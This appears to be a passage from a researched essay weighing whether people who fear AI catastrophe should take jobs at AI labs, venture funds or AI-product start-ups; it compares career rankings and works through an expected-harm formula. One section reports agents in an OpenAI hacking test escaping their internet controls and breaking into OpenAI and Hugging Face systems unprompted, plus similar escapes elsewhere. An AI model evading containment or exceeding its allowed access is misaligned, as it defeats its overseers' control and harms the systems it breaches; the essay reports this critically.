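# Choosing a job when you think AI is dangerous: the ethics of working at AI labs, in AI venture capital and on AI products

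## What the question is and who faces it

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and many of them have skills that AI companies want. They discuss whether it is ethical for someone with that belief to take a job that helps to build, fund, sell or publicise the technology, and how much harm each kind of job does.

Suppose an engineer who thinks AI is dangerous has three job offers. The first is from an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models. She would help train its next model. The second is from a venture fund, where she would work as an associate, looking for young AI companies and advising the partners on which to back. The third is from a start-up that makes an app for accountants. The start-up doesn't train a large model of its own. It sends each customer's request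 to a lab's model and pays the lab for the answer. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into Claude Fable 5.2, its top model, and $40 for every million that come out.

The engineer worries about where the work leads. At the lab she would directly improve the next model. At the fund she would steer money to companies that train models or rent them, and at the start-up she would win customers whose fees go partly to a lab. If the technology might kill most people alive, then helping it along counts against a job, whatever else the job does. This holds even though all three jobs need no defence by the usual standards, since they are legal, customers want the products, and nobody involved hopes for a disaster. Her contribution to the danger may be tiny, and it may differ a great deal between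 the three offers, so she needs some idea of its size to choose well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), now chief executive of Anthropic, describes the same worry from the employer's side. He joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and he recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer was that the size of the danger depends on what the builders of AI and the societies that govern it choose to do, so how to build AI matters as much as whether to build it. He may be right, but the engineer still has to ask whether her own presence at a lab would change any of those choices.

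### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the early 2000s. A disaster that killed a million people would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild. People who reason in these terms usually count the generations that extinction would prevent as well as the people it would kill, so a very small change in the probability of extinction can matter more to them than a large and certain benefit.

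In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put loss of control first among the threats AI could pose to humanity. He means that AI systems could act on aims their makers did not intend, and people could no longer stop them. He also fears that a single company could command an AI workforce larger than the human one, and that faster technological progress could make engineered pandemics more likely.

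Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Todd compares what is coming to the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that outperforms people at most tasks, though definitions vary. Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Todd works with three, ranging from AGI arriving by 2029 to progress levelling off for decades. He also told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI will have taken over AI research by the end of 2028, and that forecasters with good records gave about a 10% chance of the change beginning in 2026.

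These figures are informed guesses, and Clark works for a company that sells the technology. They still matter to the engineer, because if the short timeline is right, she may have most of her lifetime influence in the next two or three years. If the long one is right, she has time to spend those years learning.

Capabilities work is research or engineering that extends what the most advanced AI systems can do. Safety work mainly aims to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It includes security, policy, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The boundary between capabilities and safety work is hard to draw in practice. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, but could still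 use it for alignment, security and safety research. The blog Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company itself decides which research belongs in each category.

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because their rivals might. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure when it warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches notes. The pace of releases gives some idea of the competition, though not of how much care went into each model. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 large models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 from the same four companies over the year to that date.

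Amodei hopes that competition can also make AI companies more responsible. In what he calls a race to the top, a leading company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers prefer that company for it, and other companies copy the practice to keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to set the example, and that it thereby draws others into both races. If he is right, even a conscientious lab adds to the pressure to race, and so does anyone who makes that lab more competitive.

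### The acceleration argument

Acceleration means making transformative AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. The argument that this makes certain jobs harmful starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and that finding out will take time. Capabilities work, and the money that pays for it, shortens the time available. Anyone who does or funds this work therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps only slightly, but the catastrophe would be so large that even a slight increase may be too much.

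Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains to the 80,000 Hours audience how AI development may also speed itself up, through recursive self-improvement (RSI). A lab hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does still more of the work, so its successor arrives even sooner, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

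A person making this choice also has to estimate how far one employee or one investment moves the date, and how likely it is that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway.

### Where the debate comes from

Some people discuss job offers in terms of the probability of human extinction, a habit that comes from a few closely connected communities. LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, hosted long arguments about why a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue aims that nobody wanted. Effective altruism is a movement that took shape at about the same time, with Oxford as one of its centres. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time by comparing the likely effects of each option. The organisation 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average working life, applied that method to careers.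 It now runs a job board and advises people individually, with AI as a central concern.

If AI is going to determine how the future goes, a talented person has a strong reason to work on it and an equally strong reason to fear that her work will bring it on too soon. People who think AI is dangerous have felt this conflict from early on. Some joined AI labs or helped found them, and others think that those who did made the danger worse.

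Many people who are not researchers also face the question. Todd told Qureshi that organisations his charity considers valuable report shortages of people for operations and communications, and still need people in policy and government. He said newcomers can move into such roles within months. Someone who works in accounts, recruitment or publicity can therefore face the same choice as an engineer. Todd thinks companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, and he says people can help build political support for a pause without changing jobs.

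### The situation in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score, with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers may use, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. Since AGI has no agreed test and Brockman was launching a product, his remark is better evidence of what the labs think they are doing than of what the model can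 do.

The labs also say that AI now does a substantial part of their research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models are "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development. An outside check followed in November. METR, a donation-funded non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Rodriguez gives METR's range for the true speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes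 its own successor?* (2026) reports the estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from using AI in the research itself.

Outsiders cannot check that last number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which makes race dynamics a reason for secrecy too. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they were without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It is also hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress. Either staff overestimate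 how much the model helps them, or much of the work they now do faster was never what limited the pace of research. Human researchers remained in control of the process throughout.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones. METR had already thought it plausible that the mid-July models were past Anthropic's early warning line, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed with the company that those models carried a low risk of catastrophe.

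In July 2026 an actual failure of control occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. The models ran as agents, meaning that they could take actions on computers by themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that should have cut them off from the internet. Without any human directing them to, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to form an independent view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and was coordinated by the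 agents themselves.

The models were running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, so the incident is weak evidence about how a product on sale would behave, but much better evidence about the labs' ability to contain what they build. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's own technical account, that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One of the investigators at OpenAI wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the world might not get another such warning.

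### Those who reject the premise

Many people who look at the same events do not expect a catastrophe. Some doubt that present methods will ever produce systems powerful enough to cause one, and others expect people to keep control of whatever they build. Still others think the labs' warnings are a sales pitch. Tech Trenches likens the warnings to a song that has been playing since 2019, and notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that news broke of a delay to its next model, though it concedes that purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise. This argument concerns the labs' motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. At the other extreme, Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and thinks that such speed would probably kill everyone.

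Someone who agrees with the sceptics can judge the three offers like any others, by the pay, the colleagues and the usefulness of the product. The engineer disagrees with the sceptics, so she has to work out what her own belief, if she takes it seriously, implies about each job.

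## How AI jobs are ranked by harm

People who share the engineer's belief have tried to rank AI jobs by harm. Nobody has measured that harm, so each ranking rests on its author's judgement. The rankings conflict, mostly because they are based on different features of a job. Some are based on how close the work is to the most advanced research, others on who the employer is or where the results end up.

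### A ranking from 2022

In 2022, someone who often talked to software developers about jobs started a LessWrong discussion titled *Will working here advance AGI?* The developers did not want to help destroy the world by accident, but neither they nor their adviser could tell which companies to avoid. The adviser asked for short opinions on particular employers, because a few replies might change somebody's career.

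One reply, apparently by the user lc, ranked types of work instead. lc thought the worst thing anyone could do was capabilities work at a company trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain (which Google later merged into DeepMind). lc included firms that present themselves as alignment companies but really do capabilities research, and excluded teams inside the labs that do genuine alignment research. The second-worst was pioneering research at a general technology company such as Facebook, which might not be aiming at AGI. Below that, lc put work on general tools for machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. These included PyTorch (software for building models), specialized chips, and companies like Scale that supply training data.

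lc ranked making money for the parent companies (Facebook, Microsoft and Google), or investing in them, "somewhere deep below that". lc thought anyone in a job ranked lower still who gave a reasonable part of their income to charity or alignment work was probably doing more good than harm.

The low place for investors is surprising. Under the acceleration argument, paying for capabilities work is much like doing it, and many people who accept that argument count funding among the most harmful things a person can do. The kind of investment explains part of the difference. Someone who buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, and Microsoft receives nothing from the sale. A venture fund gives its money directly to a young company, which can spend it on researchers and computing power straight away. lc did not mention venture funds, so even though the ranking may well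 be right about shareholders, it gives the engineer no reason to think that her offer from the fund is nearly harmless.

lc also gave no idea of the distances between the levels, beyond the word "deep". One participant did offer a number, when the adviser asked about Next Silicon, a company that makes supercomputer chips. The participant guessed that 40 people going to work there would be less risky than one person going into capabilities research. On that guess, a job at the chip company does less than 2.5% of the harm of a capabilities job. But the participant knew little about the company except that its chips were not optimised for neural networks, the kind of program that AI labs train. A job designing chips for AI labs could come out much worse.

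### Avoid everything, or learn as much as possible

Another participant in the discussion objected to far more kinds of work than lc did. This participant argued that people should avoid contributing to AI at all, except at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studies alignment, and perhaps one or two other groups. The participant also objected to work on anything AI needs, including hardware, operating systems, compilers (programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run) and even the software teams use to track bugs.

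Taken literally, this rule would exclude people from much of the software industry, and a better compiler helps hospitals and banks as well as labs. The participant limited it to cases where following it would not put a person at a significant disadvantage compared with equally skilled people who don't care about AI safety. An engineer who has spent three years getting good at compilers should, on this view, keep working on them if that is how she earns the most, because a higher income will make her more influential. Someone else called this a cop-out unless she used the money on the problem. They suggested that giving away even 1% of her income would probably be enough for work as indirect as compilers, though nobody explained where that figure came from.

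Logan Zoellner gave the opposite advice in *Will working here advance AGI?*, telling readers to work wherever they will become best at machine learning. Zoellner described progress in AI as a tragedy of the commons, in which many people each gain by using a shared resource a little more and together they ruin it. Zoellner argued that stopping in time would require everyone to stop at once, and that nobody can tell which field will take AI past the danger point, since it might be compilers, hardware or AI art. People who refuse to contribute therefore achieve very little and give up almost any career in technology. Zoellner also argued that a small group of thoughtful people will probably be the ones to solve alignment, and that readers are likelier to join that group with each skill they gain. But they must still protest, and leak to the press if necessary, when their employer does something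 egregiously stupid.

In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because they consider only their own gains and losses. The engineer cares about what happens to everybody, so she has to count all the damage she adds, including the part that falls on others, even though her refusal alone will not stop AI. She can also be quite unsure which field will be decisive without treating all fields as equal. If compilers had one chance in a thousand of being decisive and training larger models had one in three, she would have a strong reason to prefer compilers.

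Zoellner's claim about skills is harder to dismiss. If a few years at a lab would make her a much better alignment researcher, the benefit could outweigh the harm from her contribution to the lab's models. One participant replied that she could build the same skills in many less dangerous places. If so, her argument for learning machine learning does little to support learning it at a lab.

### Sorting jobs by purpose

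80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) sorts jobs by their purpose. The charity drew on three surveys of people it considers expert. It thinks some jobs at AI labs are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe. These are jobs in safety research, in governance research and advocacy, in designing the company's procedures for releasing models safely, and in information security, which includes preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The charity argues that a person in such a role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

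The charity 80,000 Hours thinks the main effect of the great majority of lab jobs is to make the company more successful and bring transformative AI closer. These jobs include research on more powerful models, as well as product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding all of them unless a person trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

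This exception could matter a great deal, because a responsible company at the frontier could set an example to others, test its own systems for danger and warn the world about what it finds. If a company did that, selling its products would be good. But the charity itself warns that the labs all face the same commercial pressure, which pushes their behaviour closer together, and that a lab's current staff are a biased source because they tend to believe in the lab. The charity also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The engineer might therefore want a second opinion on how far to trust a particular lab, though the charity's default advice is to refuse most lab jobs.

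### What makes one job worse than another

For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. The respondents disagree, but they explain which features of a job they think matter, and the same features account for most of lc's ranking.

Closeness to the frontier is the most important of these for lc, and several experts define it more narrowly. One worries mainly about work on the obstacles between present systems and AGI. The biggest category is work that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, through better designs, better hardware or more efficient arithmetic. Most academic machine learning has little to do with this, so the expert thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is harmful. 80,000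 Hours likewise thought that building larger models speeds things up most, and that work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications on it, has a less direct effect. The judgement about later work looks much weaker now, because since 2024 labs have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which comes after the main run and trains a model further by rewarding it for successful answers.

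A tool's generality also matters. An engineer who makes PyTorch faster may never touch an advanced model, but she helps everyone who trains one. Improving a program that reads invoices helps hardly anyone outside accountancy. This is why lc can rank a tool maker as more harmful than someone who works directly with an AI model on a narrow task.

lc also cares about the employer's aim, and puts companies that are trying to build AGI above companies that merely do advanced research. Here it is easy to confuse the harm a company does with the harm of joining it. One participant in *Will working here advance AGI?* had the impression that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others blamed the founding of OpenAI in 2015 for badly damaging the chances of cooperation between AGI projects. The participant suggested that a person who joined in 2022 would mostly affect what the company did in the next three years.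 The employer's name can also hide large differences between teams. One of the experts surveyed by 80,000 Hours warns that companies with a reputation for safety have large teams speeding up capabilities, while some companies with a bad reputation have teams that care about alignment.

Another expert judges jobs mainly by whether their results spread. This expert argues that nobody has a plan for surviving AGI, so it is unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly, or make AI companies look so profitable that others start their own. The expert advises finding an employer that keeps its research closed and does not advance the frontier. If secrecy matters that much, lc's top two places could change order, because a researcher at a general technology company who publishes an important method gives it to every lab in the world, while a researcher at a secretive lab gives it to one.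 The secretive lab may still provoke its rivals when it releases a product that uses the method.

Replaceability matters too, because taking a job does less harm if someone else would have done the same work equally well. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to estimate to be given much weight.

### Eight jobs compared

The four approaches give the following verdicts on eight jobs, including the engineer's three offers. "Inferred" means the person did not discuss that job, and the verdict follows from their general statements.

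| Job | lc | Avoid anything AI needs | Zoellner | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models at an AI lab | Worst | Avoid | Good if it teaches the most | Avoid without strong trust in the lab |
| Alignment research at an AI lab | Exempt if genuine | Avoid | Good if it teaches the most | Often good |
| Security at an AI lab | Not ranked | Avoid (inferred) | Poor, as it teaches little machine learning (inferred) | Often good |
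| Sales at an AI lab | Near the bottom (inferred) | Avoid (inferred) | Poor, for the same reason (inferred) | Avoid without strong trust in the lab |
| Pioneering research at a general technology company | Second worst | Avoid | Good if it teaches the most | Many of the same cautions as at a lab |
| Designing AI chips | Third worst | Avoid | No reason to refuse (inferred) | Many of the same cautions as at a lab |
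| Associate at a venture fund that backs AI companies | Not ranked, though investing in parent companies is near the bottom | Avoid (inferred) | Poor, as it teaches little machine learning (inferred) | Not ranked, though fundraising for a lab is a job to avoid |
| Engineer on an app for accountants | Below the ranked jobs (inferred) | Unclear | Poor if a lab would teach more (inferred) | A good alternative if the company does not advance transformative AI |

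Only Zoellner would tell the engineer to train larger models, and only if she would learn most there. One of the experts whom 80,000 Hours surveyed would sometimes approve of the same job for a different reason. This expert thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the first two to five labs to build transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith and stop smaller labs from acting rashly. The expert therefore thinks capabilities work at a large lab is worth doing for an employee who can noticeably improve those relations. Making one lab 1% less inclined to expect betrayal by another would be enough, but a change of 0.1% might be too small to justify the job. Very few employees could make such a change, and none could measure it. The expert advises anyone who can't judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research.

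The disagreement over alignment research is partly about whether it can be separated from capabilities work. lc thought the boundary was fairly clear, and counted most of what makes money for OpenAI as capabilities work and attempts to see how models reach their answers, such as those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as alignment research. An opponent replied that stopping a model from producing racist abuse and stopping it from killing everyone probably have a lot in common. The participant who wants people to avoid everything AI needs objects that a company that makes its money by selling capabilities will eventually make its alignment researchers serve its interests. 80,000 Hours accepts that some alignment research speeds up AI, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. The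 method made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. The charity still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance.

People disagree about whether to judge security work at an AI company by the task or by the employer. Someone who objects to contributing to AI at all will object to protecting an AI company. The charity guesses that securing powerful systems is good however irresponsible their owner is, since a theft would put them in more hands. But it thinks communications work is only as good as the company it promotes.

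lc and the charity are furthest apart on sales. lc was ranking people by how directly they push research forward, and a salesperson does not push it at all. The charity counts the money she brings in, which the lab can spend on its next model. Labs had few paying customers in 2022, so lc's view was more reasonable then than it is now. One surveyed expert goes further than the charity and thinks that raising money for a lab, or creating excitement about its results, is probably worse than a junior technical job there. The fundraiser has a large effect on the lab's progress and learns little that she could later use in safety work, while the junior engineer has a small effect and learns a lot. On this view, the engineer could do less harm by accepting the lab's offer than by taking a senior job in its publicity department.

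The approaches disagree less about general technology companies and chip makers. lc ranks both below the labs because they contribute less directly to AGI. 80,000 Hours mentions them only in a note, where it applies many of its concerns to Apple, Amazon and Nvidia. But its discussion of timing gives a reason to rank chips higher. If computing power keeps growing while other progress slows, a later breakthrough could be applied immediately on an enormous scale, and AI would improve too suddenly for society to adapt. People call this a hardware overhang. Designing faster chips adds to it, so that work might do more harm than ranking it below published research suggests.

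None of the four approaches ranks venture funds. One surveyed expert argues that a single person who is worried about AI would add very little to its capabilities, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and one more would increase that number by 1/6,000. The expert excludes significant funders from this argument. An associate at a venture fund is not a significant funder, but she advises one, so the argument may not apply to her either.

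The accountants' app is the easiest of the three offers to defend. Two of the experts whom 80,000 Hours surveyed support it indirectly. One said that applying machine learning to a practical problem needs less scrutiny, and the other approved of simple capabilities work at a small lab that does not advance the state of the art. The charity adds that good products attract investment, which can pay for faster progress, so how harmless the app is depends partly on where one draws the line between a product and capabilities work. For the engineer, every approach except Zoellner's favours the app over the lab, and the fund remains the hardest offer to rank.

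### Why public ratings polarise

One participant in *Will working here advance AGI?* hoped that open discussion would produce some agreement about employers. If everyone thinks it is wrong to work for a tobacco company, fewer people will drift into working for one. But the participant also feared the opposite effect, because defending a company takes more effort than calling it evil and invites hostility, so people who think well of the labs may keep quiet. LessWrong readers could then conclude that everyone agrees the companies are bad, while employees of those companies conclude that LessWrong isn't worth their time.

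Something like this was already happening, as readers had voted Zoellner's advice down so heavily that the site hid it. At the participant's suggestion, a moderator let readers vote separately on whether a comment was worth reading and whether they agreed with it. One person credited the change with saving the discussion, although commenters still made wartime analogies. The participant also noted that people sometimes stay silent because they are wrong and have no good defence, so the silence of lab employees can't settle the matter either way.

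One reply came from someone with inside experience, a former member of OpenAI's alignment team who had spent two years there. The participant with the strictest rule had accused the team of adding to the danger. The former member defended its work and pointed to its published research, but admitted to not being objective. When asked for reasons, the critic conceded that they might not know enough about the team to criticise it in public, but still objected in general to working for companies that sell AI. The engineer may learn more from a few conversations like this with current and former lab employees than from counting the votes on each side.

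## How to estimate the harm of a capabilities job

The rankings don't show how much harm each job does. The engineer needs at least a rough estimate of that harm to judge whether the benefits of the lab's offer could outweigh it. She can get one by putting a number on each step of the acceleration argument.

According to that argument, her work at the lab brings transformative AI slightly closer and leaves slightly less time to make it safe. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, but the calculation can still help two people who disagree about the job find out which number they disagree about.

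### The formula and an example

Harm = time brought forward × added risk per unit of time × share not replaceable

The time brought forward is how much sooner transformative AI arrives because of her work. The added risk is how much the probability of a catastrophe rises for each year of lost time. The share not replaceable is the part of her work that nobody else would have done. Multiplying these three numbers together, and then by the number of people alive, gives expected deaths, which are an average over all the ways the future could go. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths.

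All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 researchers do comparable work, that 1% more researchers would speed up progress by 0.4%, and that a one-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Suppose also that 30% of the engineer's work is not replaceable.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in researchers | 1 ÷ 10,000 | 0.01% |
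| Increase in the speed of progress | 0.4 × 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Time brought forward by one year of work | 0.004% of a year | About 21 minutes |
| Added probability of catastrophe | 0.00004 years × 1 percentage point per year | 4 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 4 in 10 million × 8 billion | 3,200 |
| Expected deaths after replaceability | 30% of 3,200 | 960 |

Her year at the lab will almost certainly kill nobody, but there is a very small chance that those 21 minutes will determine whether everyone survives. The figure of 960 also leaves out any good she does, such as safety work she could do later with the skills she gains.

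The 0.4 is there because an extra person usually adds less than the average person does. Researchers duplicate one another's work and share a limited supply of computers. Without that adjustment, the engineer would divide a year of progress by 10,000 people and get about 53 minutes each. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* found the same mistake in an estimate of the good that safety researchers do. They argued that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so the average overstates what one more person adds.

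### The most important input

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The inputs people know least about therefore matter most. The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented too, though reasonable people could defend either end of each.

| Input | Low-harm value | Expected deaths | High-harm value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
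| Comparable researchers | 50,000 | 192 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| Speed-up from 1% more researchers | 0.1% | 240 | 1% | 2,400 |
| Risk added by losing a year | 0.1 points | 96 | 5 points | 4,800 |
| Share not replaceable | 5% | 160 | 100% | 3,200 |

The risk added by losing a year has the widest range of the four inputs and is the only one that could plausibly be negative. If AI is safer when it comes sooner, the same job saves lives. A year of work causes about one expected death if all four inputs take their low-harm values, and 200,000 if they all take their high-harm values.

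An earlier estimate came out near the bottom of that range. *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (BOTEC stands for back-of-the-envelope calculation) considers a machine-learning project that would take an engineer 400 hours, or a fifth of a working year. It estimates that the project would shorten the lives of existing people by about 17 years in total, or roughly 370 hours for every hour worked. If each death means 40 lost years of life, that comes to about two deaths per year of work, about 1/450 of the number in the example above. It still concludes that this harm probably outweighs everything else about the project.

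### How much one more researcher speeds up progress

A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. In the survey by 80,000 Hours, one expert made a single person's effect look negligible by comparing that person with 6,000 NeurIPS authors. But using 6,000 researchers in the formula instead of 10,000 makes the estimated harm larger than in the example. The engineer's year of work then brings AI forward by 35 minutes and causes about 1,600 expected deaths after adjusting for replaceability. The expert's conclusion depends instead on a belief mentioned in passing, that shortening timelines now does not reduce safety much.

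The number of NeurIPS authors is also a poor estimate of the size of the field, because it includes academics whose work has little to do with AGI and omits engineers at the labs who publish nothing. Another expert in the survey thinks that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of total progress. If the engineer contributes ten times as much as the average researcher, the 21 minutes become three and a half hours, though in her first year she may well contribute less than average.

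The charity 80,000 Hours does not dispute the expert's arithmetic, but it is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The charity advises people to look hard for another place to learn the same skills, though it also thinks it would be dogmatic to rule out ever doing some harm as part of a plan to do more good.

Economic theory offers a rough check on the invented 0.4. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat AI research as something a lab produces from human researchers, computing power for experiments, and AI systems that do research. If the lab spends efficiently, 1% more of any input raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Otherwise the lab could get more research for the same money by shifting spending between inputs. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers'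 salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more researchers would mean about 0.33% more research effort, which is close to 0.4.

But models improve through more computing power as well as through research. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. Measured by growth rates, better methods account for a little over 40% of the combined improvement. Taking that share of 0.33 gives roughly 0.14. With that value, the engineer's year brings AI forward by about 7 minutes and causes about 340 expected deaths, though this assumes that methods improve in proportion to research effort.

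A shortage of computing power could reduce the effect further. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods are useless until a lab has enough computing power to exploit them. If the engineer finds an improvement 21 minutes early but the lab then has to wait for a data centre, the wait uses up some or all of those minutes. But 80,000 Hours points out that progress at one company may speed up others, because ideas leak and rivals feel pressure to respond. However, the companies compete for the same staff and chips, so a gain for one may slow another down.

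### Whether someone else would do the work

80,000 Hours thinks people make a weak argument when they say that turning down an AI lab's offer changes nothing because so many others apply. In the formula, their argument means that the share not replaceable is close to zero. Hiring is imperfect, but a lab that chooses the engineer probably expects her to do the job better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people, in which case one more applicant means more work gets done.

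How much of her work the lab would lose if she refused the job depends on whom it would hire instead. It would lose all of her work if it left the post empty, but only an eighth if it hired a runner-up who gets seven-eighths as much done. The 30% in the example would fit a one-in-five chance that the post stays empty and a four-in-five chance that the lab hires that runner-up (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3). If a lab hires everyone above a certain standard, her refusal is more like leaving a post empty, because the lab would have hired the runner-up anyway.

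She should also consider where the runner-up goes. If she takes the post, the runner-up may join a rival lab, in which case the supply of capabilities researchers grows by almost one person. If the runner-up goes into safety work or leaves AI, the supply grows by less. These effects are hard to estimate, so she should use a wide range, such as the 5% to 100% in the table, rather than assume zero. If she believes the job does serious harm, even 5% leaves 160 expected deaths a year.

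Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks each person who declines to speed up AI gives humanity a little more time, whether or not anyone else does the same (Rob Bensinger wrote up Soares's views in late 2022 in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*). He is right that one person can have an effect without an agreement with other researchers. But if an equally good person takes the job the next day, refusing it gains very little time.

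### Work after the main training run

80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that work after the main training run accelerates AI less than building larger models does. If that is right, an engineer who works on the later stages of training could use a much smaller estimate of how much sooner AI advances come because of her work.

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave a strong reason to doubt that view. It applied reinforcement learning to a model that had finished its main training run, rewarding correct answers. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The method suits mathematics unusually well because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can also check much of the programming that AI research requires.

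Estimates of overall progress vary too much to show how much the stages after the main training run contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better methods make the main run three times as efficient each year. For the whole process, including the later stages, they cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5 times a year and a 2026 estimate of 10 times. About half of the progress may come from the later stages if the true figure is 10, but nearly all of it comes from the main run if the figure is 3.5. They also note that labs have published little about how the gains from reinforcement learning grow as they spend more on it, so outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is closer.

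The engineer should therefore not assume that working on reinforcement learning at a lab does less harm than scaling up the main training run. The 2024 view remains more plausible for someone who adapts a finished model to a narrow task, as the accountants' start-up does.

### What one person adds when AI writes the code

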